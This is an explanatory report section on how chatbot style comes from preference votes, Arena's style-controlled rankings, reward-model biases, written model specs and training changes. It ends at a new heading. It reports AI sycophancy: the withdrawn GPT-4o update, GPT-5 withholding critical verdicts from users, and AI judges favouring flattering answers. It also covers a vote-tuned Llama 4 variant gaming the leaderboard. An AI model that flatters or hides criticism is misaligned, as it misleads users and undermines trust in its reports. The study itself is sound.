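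Only some of the profiles in earlier sections fit these preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long, heavily formatted answers and seldom admitted uncertainty, as a model trained on such votes might. Its frequent compliments are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.1-Chat was terse and plain, the opposite of what voters favoured, and GPT-5-Chat often ended with follow-up questions, which voters slightly disliked. OpenAI must have used different preferences for these models or given other goals more weight.

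### Other raters, other preferences

The MultiPref collection has five ratings for each pair of answers: two from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 pairs and split each human group's ratings into two sets, so the table gives two scores for each of these groups.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.38 |
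| More structured formatting | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | -0.26 / -0.27 | -0.31 / -0.32 | -0.32 |

All the raters had similar preferences, but GPT-4 Turbo's choices followed most of these traits more closely than people's did, and experts' choices followed them least. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo, and to a lesser extent the non-experts, may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, a developer that replaces expert raters with a model may end up with a wordier, more heavily formatted chatbot. On length, though, GPT-4 Turbo hardly differed from the non-experts.

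Politeness had a strength of 0.14 in MultiPref, compared with 0.01 in the Arena data. About 34% of MultiPref pairs differed in politeness, so raters must have picked the politer answer in roughly 70% of those. The difference between the datasets may arise because Arena visitors judge answers to their own questions and mostly want the information, while MultiPref raters judge answers to other people's prompts and may pay more attention to manners. This is only a guess, since the prompts and models also differ. Raters in PRISM, which covers controversial topics, also preferred more polite and less casual language. Whether preference data can explain a model's politeness therefore depends on whose preferences the developer collected.

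All these strengths are correlations. Voters who pick a longer answer may want the extra facts in it, and the judge's ratings for factual correctness tend to match its ratings for length. The collections are also public and fairly old, while the leading developers train on private data, which can include ratings from users of their own apps. Such ratings played a part in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

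### How style control works

Chatbot Arena's organisers have tried to separate the effect of style from that of quality. The site began within the research group LMSYS and later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. Its leaderboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chat model a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published that August, adds style to the prediction:

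x = (quality of A − quality of B) + (w₁ × length difference) + (w₂ × heading difference) + (w₃ × bold difference) + (w₄ × list difference)

Chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The w's are weights that show how much each feature matters. A computer finds the weights and the quality ratings together by choosing the values that best predict the votes. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary in these features. If a model wins more often with its long answers than with its short ones, the weight for length rises.

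Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers:

Difference = (A's count − B's count) ÷ (A's count + B's count)

LMSYS measures length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A gap of 20 tokens is small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40. The formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. LMSYS then rescales the differences to make the weights for different features comparable.

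#### A worked example

Suppose model B is better than model A by 0.2, but A's answer is longer and has more headings, bold text and lists. To keep the arithmetic simple, let A lead by exactly one unit on each rescaled feature. With LMSYS's measured weights, the sum is:

| Part of the formula | Contribution to x |
|---|---|
| Quality | -0.200 |
| Length | +0.249 |
| Lists | +0.031 |
| Headings | +0.024 |
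| Bold text | +0.019 |
| Total | +0.123 |

A's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.123)), or 53%. If the two answers had the same length and formatting, x would be −0.2 and A would win 45% of the time. If A always had this style advantage, an ordinary ranking would put A above B, while a style-controlled ranking would put B first.

#### What the weights show

LMSYS also calculated the weights with only some of the features in the formula.

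| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Lists seem to matter much more when an analysis leaves out length, because long answers tend to contain more lists. This overlap may also explain why structured formatting scored as high as verbosity in the analysis by Findeis and colleagues, who examined each trait separately. Much of voters' apparent preference for structure may be a preference for longer answers.

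Bold text has little effect here, since its weight of 0.019 means about a 2% increase in the odds of winning. But in the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, bold text was the formatting feature most clearly linked to winning. The two studies cover different voters and models and may not control for the same things, so neither shows how much bold text matters in general.

Some models' ranks changed a great deal after the correction, as these examples from the main leaderboard show:

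| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for markdown helped Claude 3 Opus far more than controlling for length did, so it may have lost votes because of its plain formatting. With both controls, it rose from 14th to 7th on difficult prompts, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. The version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT stayed first on both leaderboards.

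Style control can also over-correct. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answers get longer and may also become more accurate. The formula could then attribute some of the benefit of accuracy to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and says it wants to run randomised trials, in which researchers would change the style of an answer and measure the effect on votes.

### Adding tone and emoji

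In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the formula. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned each chatbot's side of a conversation to one of five tones, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
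| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Very negative tone | -0.003 |
| Emoji | -0.004 |
| Neutral tone | -0.026 |
| Negative tone | -0.043 |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Tone looks less important in the weights, where very positive and neutral differ by only 0.054, less than a quarter of the weight for length. The win rates don't correct for other factors, so very positive answers may have won partly because they were longer or came from better models.

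A very negative tone beat a merely negative one in 65% of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted.

None of this isolates the effect of flattery. LMArena's example of a very positive answer responds to a question about which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. The answer calls the question "delightful" and later "wonderfully niche", but it is also long, enthusiastic and full of emoji, and the classifier gives all of it a single label. A separate feature for compliments would show whether praise wins votes after controlling for the other features.

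The tiny weight for emoji agrees with the 0.00 that Findeis and colleagues found. But *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models strongly favour emoji, lists, links and bold text. An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different tasks. In the French votes, for example, emoji were associated with winning in writing tasks but not in requests for advice or code.

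### How the leaderboard treats style now

Arena still uses style control. Its *FAQ* says the site extends the Bradley-Terry system with extra features to control for style. The company has published the code behind its rankings, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains that an extension of the basic model produces the style-controlled leaderboards. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found the style weights fairly stable over time.

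According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched its ranking of search-based models to the ordinary method in August 2025 because style had different effects on that leaderboard. In May 2026, it used the same approach to correct for two other biases in votes from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model by the same developer had written the earlier replies.

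The correction changes the ranking but not the votes, so a developer that trains on uncorrected votes can still teach its model to write longer answers, even if these no longer improve its position on the leaderboard. The published formulas also leave out many traits, so a model could still rank higher through habits such as sounding more confident.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, an experimental version with a very different style was competing on Chatbot Arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's organisers called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and promised to add the released version to the leaderboard.

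Findeis and colleagues sent the same prompts to the released model and compared its answers with the published ones. A positive score means the experimental version showed more of the trait.

| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | -0.14 |
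| More formal language | -0.37 |
| More concise | -0.75 |

The experimental version was also worse at following instructions about format, so its style may have caused problems for someone who needed, say, a table with exactly three columns.

The comparison suggests how a model can turn out when its developer aims for votes. The experimental version's extra length and bold text match voters' preferences in the Arena data. But it also complimented the question far more often than the released version (0.92), although voters had favoured compliments only slightly. Meta may have trained it on other preference data, or the training may have amplified a small advantage. Without a description of Meta's method, it's impossible to tell which.

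It is also hard to say how many places the experimental version of Maverick gained from its style. In an ordinary ranking of votes released in July 2025, it came ninth, between an early version of Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, published by Arena (2026), those two neighbours were 158th and 161st, while the released Maverick was 260th out of 427. The gap is about 100 places, but the two rankings use different votes and possibly different corrections for style. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version and Grok 3 both fell in the ranking when they controlled for style, sentiment and emoji, while Claude 3.7 rose.

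Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers may still privately test several unreleased variants, so they can find out which style voters like best and release that one.

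### What reward models learn from the votes

A reward model may exaggerate the preferences of the raters it learned from. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Their sycophantic answers agree with the user and flatter them, as in a reply about the benefits of exercise that begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

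For each trait, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to show more of that trait. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the result without the trait, so that both answers in the final pair were its rewrites. The two answers should therefore differ mainly in that trait, which makes this a better test than a simple correlation.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four open reward models and three chat models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They used two measures:

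- Skew = pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the trait ÷ all pairs
- Miscalibration = pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority ÷ all pairs

The reward models scored the answer with lists higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five traits, their ratings differed from people's preferences in 39.4% of cases. They differed most on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time, and least on lists, mainly because people liked lists too.

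#### Flattery and AI judges

People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The models still disagreed with people in 40.6% of cases because they chose the sycophantic answer in different cases. If people and a model had each chosen it half the time independently, they would have disagreed in 50% of cases, so 40.6% is not much better than chance.

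The chat models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time. This suggests that a model could learn to flatter from AI feedback even when human raters don't favour flattery. It doesn't show that any developer's model became flattering this way, since a developer can instruct its AI judge to penalise flattery.

#### From training data to bias

All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference data, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

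In the test pairs, where little else differed between the answers, people slightly disliked these traits on average (a correlation of -0.12 between the amount of a trait and their choices), while the reward models favoured them (+0.36). A likely reason is that in ordinary data the traits often occur alongside real merits. An answer may contain a technical term because the writer knows the subject, but a reward model can learn to score the term itself highly.

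#### A remedy that helps with some traits

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given trait, such as jargon, had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labeled as rejected. A model trained on enough of these pairs should learn that the trait doesn't make a poor answer good. They also mixed in ordinary Arena examples to keep the training data varied.

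Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results varied by trait:

| Trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | -22.8 points |
| Jargon | -17.1 points |
| Length | -3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
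| Lists | +4.7 points |

Before the extra training, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. The extra examples therefore overcorrected and made the results worse for both. A developer should measure each bias before trying to remove it.

The gain on length was also small, which is disappointing because length has by far the largest weight in the Arena votes. The study tested only single questions in English and didn't train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot's style would change.

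Newer reward models have similar problems. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong ones and found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular models. If a developer's reward model favours answers that sound like Claude, for example, training could move its chatbot towards Claude's style without using Claude's answers as examples. Like direct copying, this could explain some of the similarities between developers' models. To test this, researchers could train copies of one chat model with reward models that favour different styles, then check whether a classifier mistakes each copy for the model whose style its reward model favoured.

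## Tracing style to written rules and training changes

Chatbot Arena voters preferred long, structured answers, so their votes can't explain why GPT-5.1-Chat became so terse. Some developers publish rules for how their models should write, and OpenAI has also explained several of its training changes in detail. These documents are more direct evidence of how models were tuned than public votes are. But the rules describe what a developer wants, and a model may not follow them.

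### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the most detailed public rules on style. The 27 October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules are second, followed by instructions from companies that build on its models, and then users' instructions. Guidelines are last, and a model may set them aside when the context suggests that the user would want something else.

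Most of OpenAI's style rules are guidelines, so a user can change the tone without asking for a change. If someone opens with "yooooooooo", OpenAI wants a casual reply, and its example of a good one includes an emoji. It marks the same reply as a mistake when the user opens with a plain "Hello". The rule against sycophancy has more authority, so only an explicit instruction can override it.

| Topic | OpenAI's rule | Measured behaviour |
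|---|---|---|
| Bold text and lists | Use them "judiciously" to help the user scan the answer | GPT-5-Chat used far more bold text than GPT-4o, GPT-5.1-Chat far less |
| Politeness | "courteous, comprehensible, and not overly casual" | GPT-5.3-Chat was less polite and more casual than GPT-4o |
| Warmth | "frank, genuine friendliness" | GPT-5.1-Chat was less friendly than GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Chat friendlier |
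| Praise | Be a "firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise" | GPT-5 withheld 40.6% of its critical verdicts from the users concerned |
| Caveats | Avoid "excessive hedging" and disclaimers | GPT-6-astra added unsupported qualifications to research papers |
| Follow-up questions | Ask relevant ones, "not merely to keep the conversation going" | GPT-5-Chat ended with a question far more often than GPT-4o |

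Some of these rules are too vague to predict a style. A developer could defend either GPT-5-Chat's heavy use of bold text or GPT-5.1-Chat's sparing use as "judicious". OpenAI revised the document in September and October 2025, between the two releases, but its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to the formatting rule.

The rule on warmth also stayed in place. It was in the October version, before GPT-5.1 came out, and the December revision mainly added principles for teenage users. Yet both judge models rated GPT-5.3-Chat much friendlier than GPT-5.1-Chat. The unchanged rule can't explain that difference by itself, so OpenAI must have changed something else, such as how it trained the model to be warm.

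#### What the examples add

OpenAI illustrates its rules with good and bad replies, which are often more informative than the rules themselves. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The good reply calls the poem "unique and evocative", suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The bad reply praises the poem similarly but doesn't mention the syllable pattern. OpenAI therefore faults the missing criticism rather than the praise, so a model could follow the rule and still score high for compliments.

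OpenAI asks for follow-up questions only when they are useful, but many of the good replies to personal messages in its examples end with one, including those about a law school offer, a pizza party and a dread of Mondays. A model that learned from replies like these might well end most of its answers with a question.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes for uncertainty from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It treats "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault when the model has correctly recalled a well-known fact. Confidence scores can't test whether a model follows this ranking because they ignore accuracy.

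#### How well the models comply

OpenAI acknowledges in the October version that its models don't yet fully reflect the document. It also tests how well the models comply with the document, including on personality and tone. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The reasoning models scored slightly higher, at 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

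The increase in compliance from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI's training has brought its models closer to the rules. However, overall compliance is a poor measure of style. OpenAI's chat models went from long, heavily formatted answers to short, plain ones between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, but compliance rose by only two percentage points. A separate figure for each style rule would be more useful.

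### Rules from Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's rules have changed in form over time. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that the constitution Anthropic published in 2023 was mainly about the content of answers. It consisted of instructions for comparing two answers, in the form "Choose the response which is more...". Anthropic later began training for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but it hasn't disclosed the full method.

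In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic describes Claude's character in prose and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". This fits the results from Li and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld criticism less often than the other six models, though it still did so in more than a quarter of cases. However, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 about four months before it published the constitution. Earlier drafts may have shaped the model, but the published wording alone isn't evidence that they did.

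Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4, it told the model never to open by calling a question good, great or fascinating. Developers don't usually forbid something that never happens, so the model probably had this habit without the instruction. The prompt applies only in the apps, whereas Findeis and colleagues used the programming interface. Their finding that Claude Sonnet 4 complimented questions about as often as GPT-4o may therefore overstate how much praise app users received.

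Meta took a similar approach in April 2025, telling Llama 4 in a suggested system prompt to avoid preachy phrases such as "it's important to" and "it's crucial to". Companies that run Llama can leave this prompt out, so two services using the same Llama model may differ in how often their replies sound preachy.

### How character training works

Maiya and colleagues directly tested whether a written description can cause a style, which none of these comparisons between rules and behaviour shows. They trained small open versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 to match their own written descriptions of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones. The refusals about steroids that Lambert quotes come from these models.

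The training has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Training then makes the small model more likely to give answers like the larger model's and less likely to give answers like its own.
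3. The small model, now partly in character, writes about itself and holds conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers train it on the resulting texts.

#### Learning from pairs of answers

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference data without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

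Loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(C − R))))

C is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's current probability to its probability when training began. R is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The constant β, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sensitive the method is to these changes.

At the start of training, neither answer's likelihood has changed, so C and R are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the in-character answer 7.4 times as likely and the ordinary answer 7.4 times less likely, C becomes 2, R becomes −2, and the loss falls to 0.51. Maiya and colleagues also added two terms to the loss to keep the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour and to help it learn the preferred answers.

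Some of the prompts for this stage came from an existing collection of general requests. The researchers also wrote several prompts to suit each statement in the constitution, and Llama 3.3 70B expanded these into a longer list. A model learns playful banter much faster from prompts that give it a chance to joke.

#### Learning from its own descriptions

For the third stage, each model answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each. In response to a prompt for a long, Wikipedia-style biography, the Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles, including always staying chill. The researchers added 2,000 conversations between two copies of the model, including one in which two sarcastic models analysed the process of watching paint dry.

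These 12,000 texts were meant to teach details of the character that the short constitution doesn't mention. They also seem to make the character more stable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier guessed the persona from the second answer. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained on only the first two stages and 0.86 to 0.95 for models trained on all three.

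#### Training compared with a system prompt

When Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play, personas that came only from a system prompt often broke down, as Lambert also reports. The researchers also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal calculations as it writes.

Steering was reliable for Llama and Gemma but unreliable for Qwen, and training was the most reliable method on average. A judge model rated the trained version more coherent than the prompted one in 89% of comparisons for Llama but only 57% for Gemma.

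Because system prompts instil habits only weakly, asking a chat model to stop role-playing can help show where a habit comes from when the model's training is secret. If the habit disappears, it may come from the system prompt, but if it persists, it more likely comes from training. The test can't be conclusive, since some prompted habits survived this request and some trained ones didn't.

#### What caused the change

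The researchers compared each model before and after training, so they can be confident that the training changed its character. They can be less sure how much of the change came from the constitution, because the small models also learned from answers by GLM 4.5 Air and could have picked up some of GLM's habits along with the persona.

The researchers measured which of about 150 traits each model preferred to adopt, using the same kind of test that Krishna and colleagues later used. Before training with the loving constitution, Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable and even anxious. After training, the average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

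Similar written rules could therefore make rival developers' models more alike. But the three models shared a teacher as well as a constitution, and GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge. Repeating the experiment with a different teacher for each model and a judge from another developer would show how much of the convergence comes from the constitution.

Maiya and colleagues accept that relying on model judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results show that a short description can produce a lasting change in style, but OpenAI and Anthropic may get different effects with their much larger models and longer documents.

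### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update shows how training can work against a developer's own rules. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the February 2025 version also described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of what went wrong, OpenAI acknowledged that aims such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. A model that follows a rule about warmth too closely can break the rule against flattery.

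OpenAI gave users little warning in its release note of 25 April, which mentioned subtle changes that made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Four days later, OpenAI reported that it had reversed the update because the answers were too agreeable.

#### How the rewards changed

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found that each change looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

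An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that training gives each answer a main score and a thumbs score:

| Answer | Main score | Thumbs score | Total at 80% main, 20% thumbs | Total at 60% main, 40% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Flattery | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Training favours honest criticism with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, even though the answers and their separate scores are the same. A developer that checks only whether each reward signal makes sense could miss this.

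#### Why the tests missed it

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results, a decision it later said was wrong.

The user trial and the thumbs signal both measured whether people liked the answers, so their agreement was poor evidence that the update was good for users. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

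Going back to the earlier model restored more balanced answers, which is strong evidence that the update caused the problem but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the thumbs signal is one of several changes that may have contributed. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one change.

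### GPT-5 and the complaints of coldness

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to the model's system card, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question". It said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Users could also choose from several personalities.

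The announced change to a warmer style may explain why GPT-5-Chat complimented the user's question more often than GPT-4o in the tests by Findeis and colleagues. The timing and the wording of the announcement both fit. But the name "gpt-5-chat" has no date, so it's unclear whether the tested version included the change. The result is consistent with the fall in sycophancy, since praise and agreement can change separately.

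#### A log of changes in tone

OpenAI has continued to adjust its models' tone, as these examples from its release notes show:

| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | GPT-4o | More enthusiastic use of emoji |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o | Fewer emoji and levels of markdown, slightly more concise |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
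| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, with key information first |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer answers that are too long or have too many bullet points |

Two of these changes partly reverse earlier ones. GPT-4o used more emoji from January 2025 and fewer from March, and GPT-5.2 Instant became more conversational and then more measured within three weeks. OpenAI may have been correcting changes that went too far. A reviewer who tested either model only once during these periods could easily have described a temporary setting as the company's style.

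OpenAI made the January change to GPT-5.2 Instant through ChatGPT's system prompt, so a test through the API would probably have missed it. The February update applied to both ChatGPT and the API.

These notes describe OpenAI's intentions, and few of them contain measurements. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it said it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed but was still working out how to measure this. The notes have become more specific since then, but a phrase like "more natural" is still hard to test.

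#### Conflicting reports about GPT-5.1

Users' impressions can conflict with measured scores. According to OpenAI, users complained after GPT-5.1's launch that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. Yet both judge models rated GPT-5.1-Chat less friendly than GPT-4o and much less friendly than GPT-5-Chat.

Both findings could be right. The complaints probably came from ChatGPT users, while the scores come from single everyday questions sent through the API. Testing the model on the same personal conversations in ChatGPT and through the API would show whether the difference comes from the app or from the subject matter.

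### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The complaints about GPT-5.1 led to the most complete public account of how a verbal habit developed. Staff checked the model for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. They weren't especially alarmed until GPT-5.4 brought another increase.

The habit was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word therefore came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

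Nerdy's playful system prompt alone could have caused this difference, so the team compared answers that the model had written for the same tasks during training, with and without creature words. The reward signal for Nerdy tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

They still had to explain why goblins appeared in other conversations, since this reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. They tracked the mentions during training and found that the rate without the prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it. If the rate doubled with the prompt, for example, it also roughly doubled without it, though from a much lower level.

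The example answers for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins, and the team identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal tics. Most mentions of frogs, however, were justified. The company then removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

#### How strong the evidence is

Each step rules out some other explanations. For instance, if the model had mentioned goblins only because they were popular online, the mentions wouldn't have been so concentrated in one personality. The most direct test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. OpenAI reports no such test and says only that the evidence suggests the habit spread from Nerdy.

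Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy, so the prompt must have caused some of them. But GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option in ChatGPT, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. That increase must have another source, and the example answers used in training are a likely one.

PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* says Wired reported on an instruction in the coding tool Codex before OpenAI had explained it. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

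OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, so anyone can send GPT-5.5 the same requests with and without the instruction and count the mentions of goblins in its replies.

### Working back from a style to its cause

Outsiders usually have less information than OpenAI had about the goblins, and may notice only that a new version sounds different. If the two versions share a base model (the model before post-training), the difference probably comes from post-training or the system prompt. Outsiders can't tell which from the change in style, and developers often don't reveal whether two releases share a base model.

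#### Separating the model from the system prompt

The best test uses every combination of the old and new models with the old and new system prompts. Suppose an app's answers used to contain a compliment 40% of the time and now do so 10% of the time. The full test might give these results:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 18% |
| New model | 30% | 10% |

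The new prompt reduces compliments by 20 to 22 percentage points and the new model reduces them by 8 to 10, so most of the change comes from the prompt. A researcher who tested the models only with the old prompt would have seen compliments fall from 40% to 30% and missed most of the difference users experienced.

This test requires access to both models and the text of both prompts. Anthropic publishes its prompts, so the test can be run on Claude models as long as the older one is still available. With OpenAI's models, hidden instructions may affect the results even when the tester uses no system prompt. OpenAI says in its Model Spec that it may add system messages to requests sent through the programming interface, and that the companies sending those requests may not know about the added messages.

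Other settings can change too, such as how long a model reasons. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at two settings because users preferred faster answers. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake and didn't fix this until 4 February. If the model's answers became shorter or less careful in those weeks, the cause might have been the reduced reasoning time rather than new training or a new prompt.

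#### When a rule matches the behaviour

A match between a rule and a model's behaviour doesn't show that the rule caused the behaviour. OpenAI treats an emoji in reply to a plain greeting as a mistake, and its models rarely use emoji in everyday answers. But Claude and Gemini rarely use them either, so there may be a common cause, such as similar training data. A developer might also write a rule to describe what its model already does.

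A match between a written rule and a model's behaviour is better evidence that the rule shaped the behaviour if the rule is unusual and the behaviour changes soon after the rule does. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec and clarified how models should handle false premises. Researchers could test whether OpenAI models trained after that date admit their limits more often than earlier ones, and whether other developers' models changed by the same amount over the same period. If only OpenAI's models changed, the new rule would be a plausible cause but not a certain one, because OpenAI may have changed its reward signals or training data at the same time.

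#### Open models and developers' accounts

Models with public weights allow a stronger test, especially when the developer releases a copy from each stage of training. Researchers can send the same prompts to every copy and find the stage at which a habit appears, as Qiu and colleagues did with OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Maiya and colleagues have released their trained models, data and code, so other teams can also remove one statement from a constitution, repeat the training and measure what changes. If a model trained without the statement about banter no longer teases users, that statement probably caused the teasing.

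For closed models such as GPT and Claude, the developer's own account is often the only evidence about training. Its value depends on what the developer measured. OpenAI's report on the goblins includes rates, a comparison of rewards and a search of the training data. Its report on the GPT-4o update gives a plausible explanation but doesn't separate the effects of each change. A release note that describes a "more natural" style shows the developer's aim, but testing whether the update achieved it requires comparing answers from before and after.

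## What else changes when tone is tuned

If researchers compare a model's answers before and after an update only for friendliness, they won't learn whether the model also became less accurate or more likely to agree with users. Several research teams have tested for such side effects by deliberately changing a model's tone.

### Training models to be warmer

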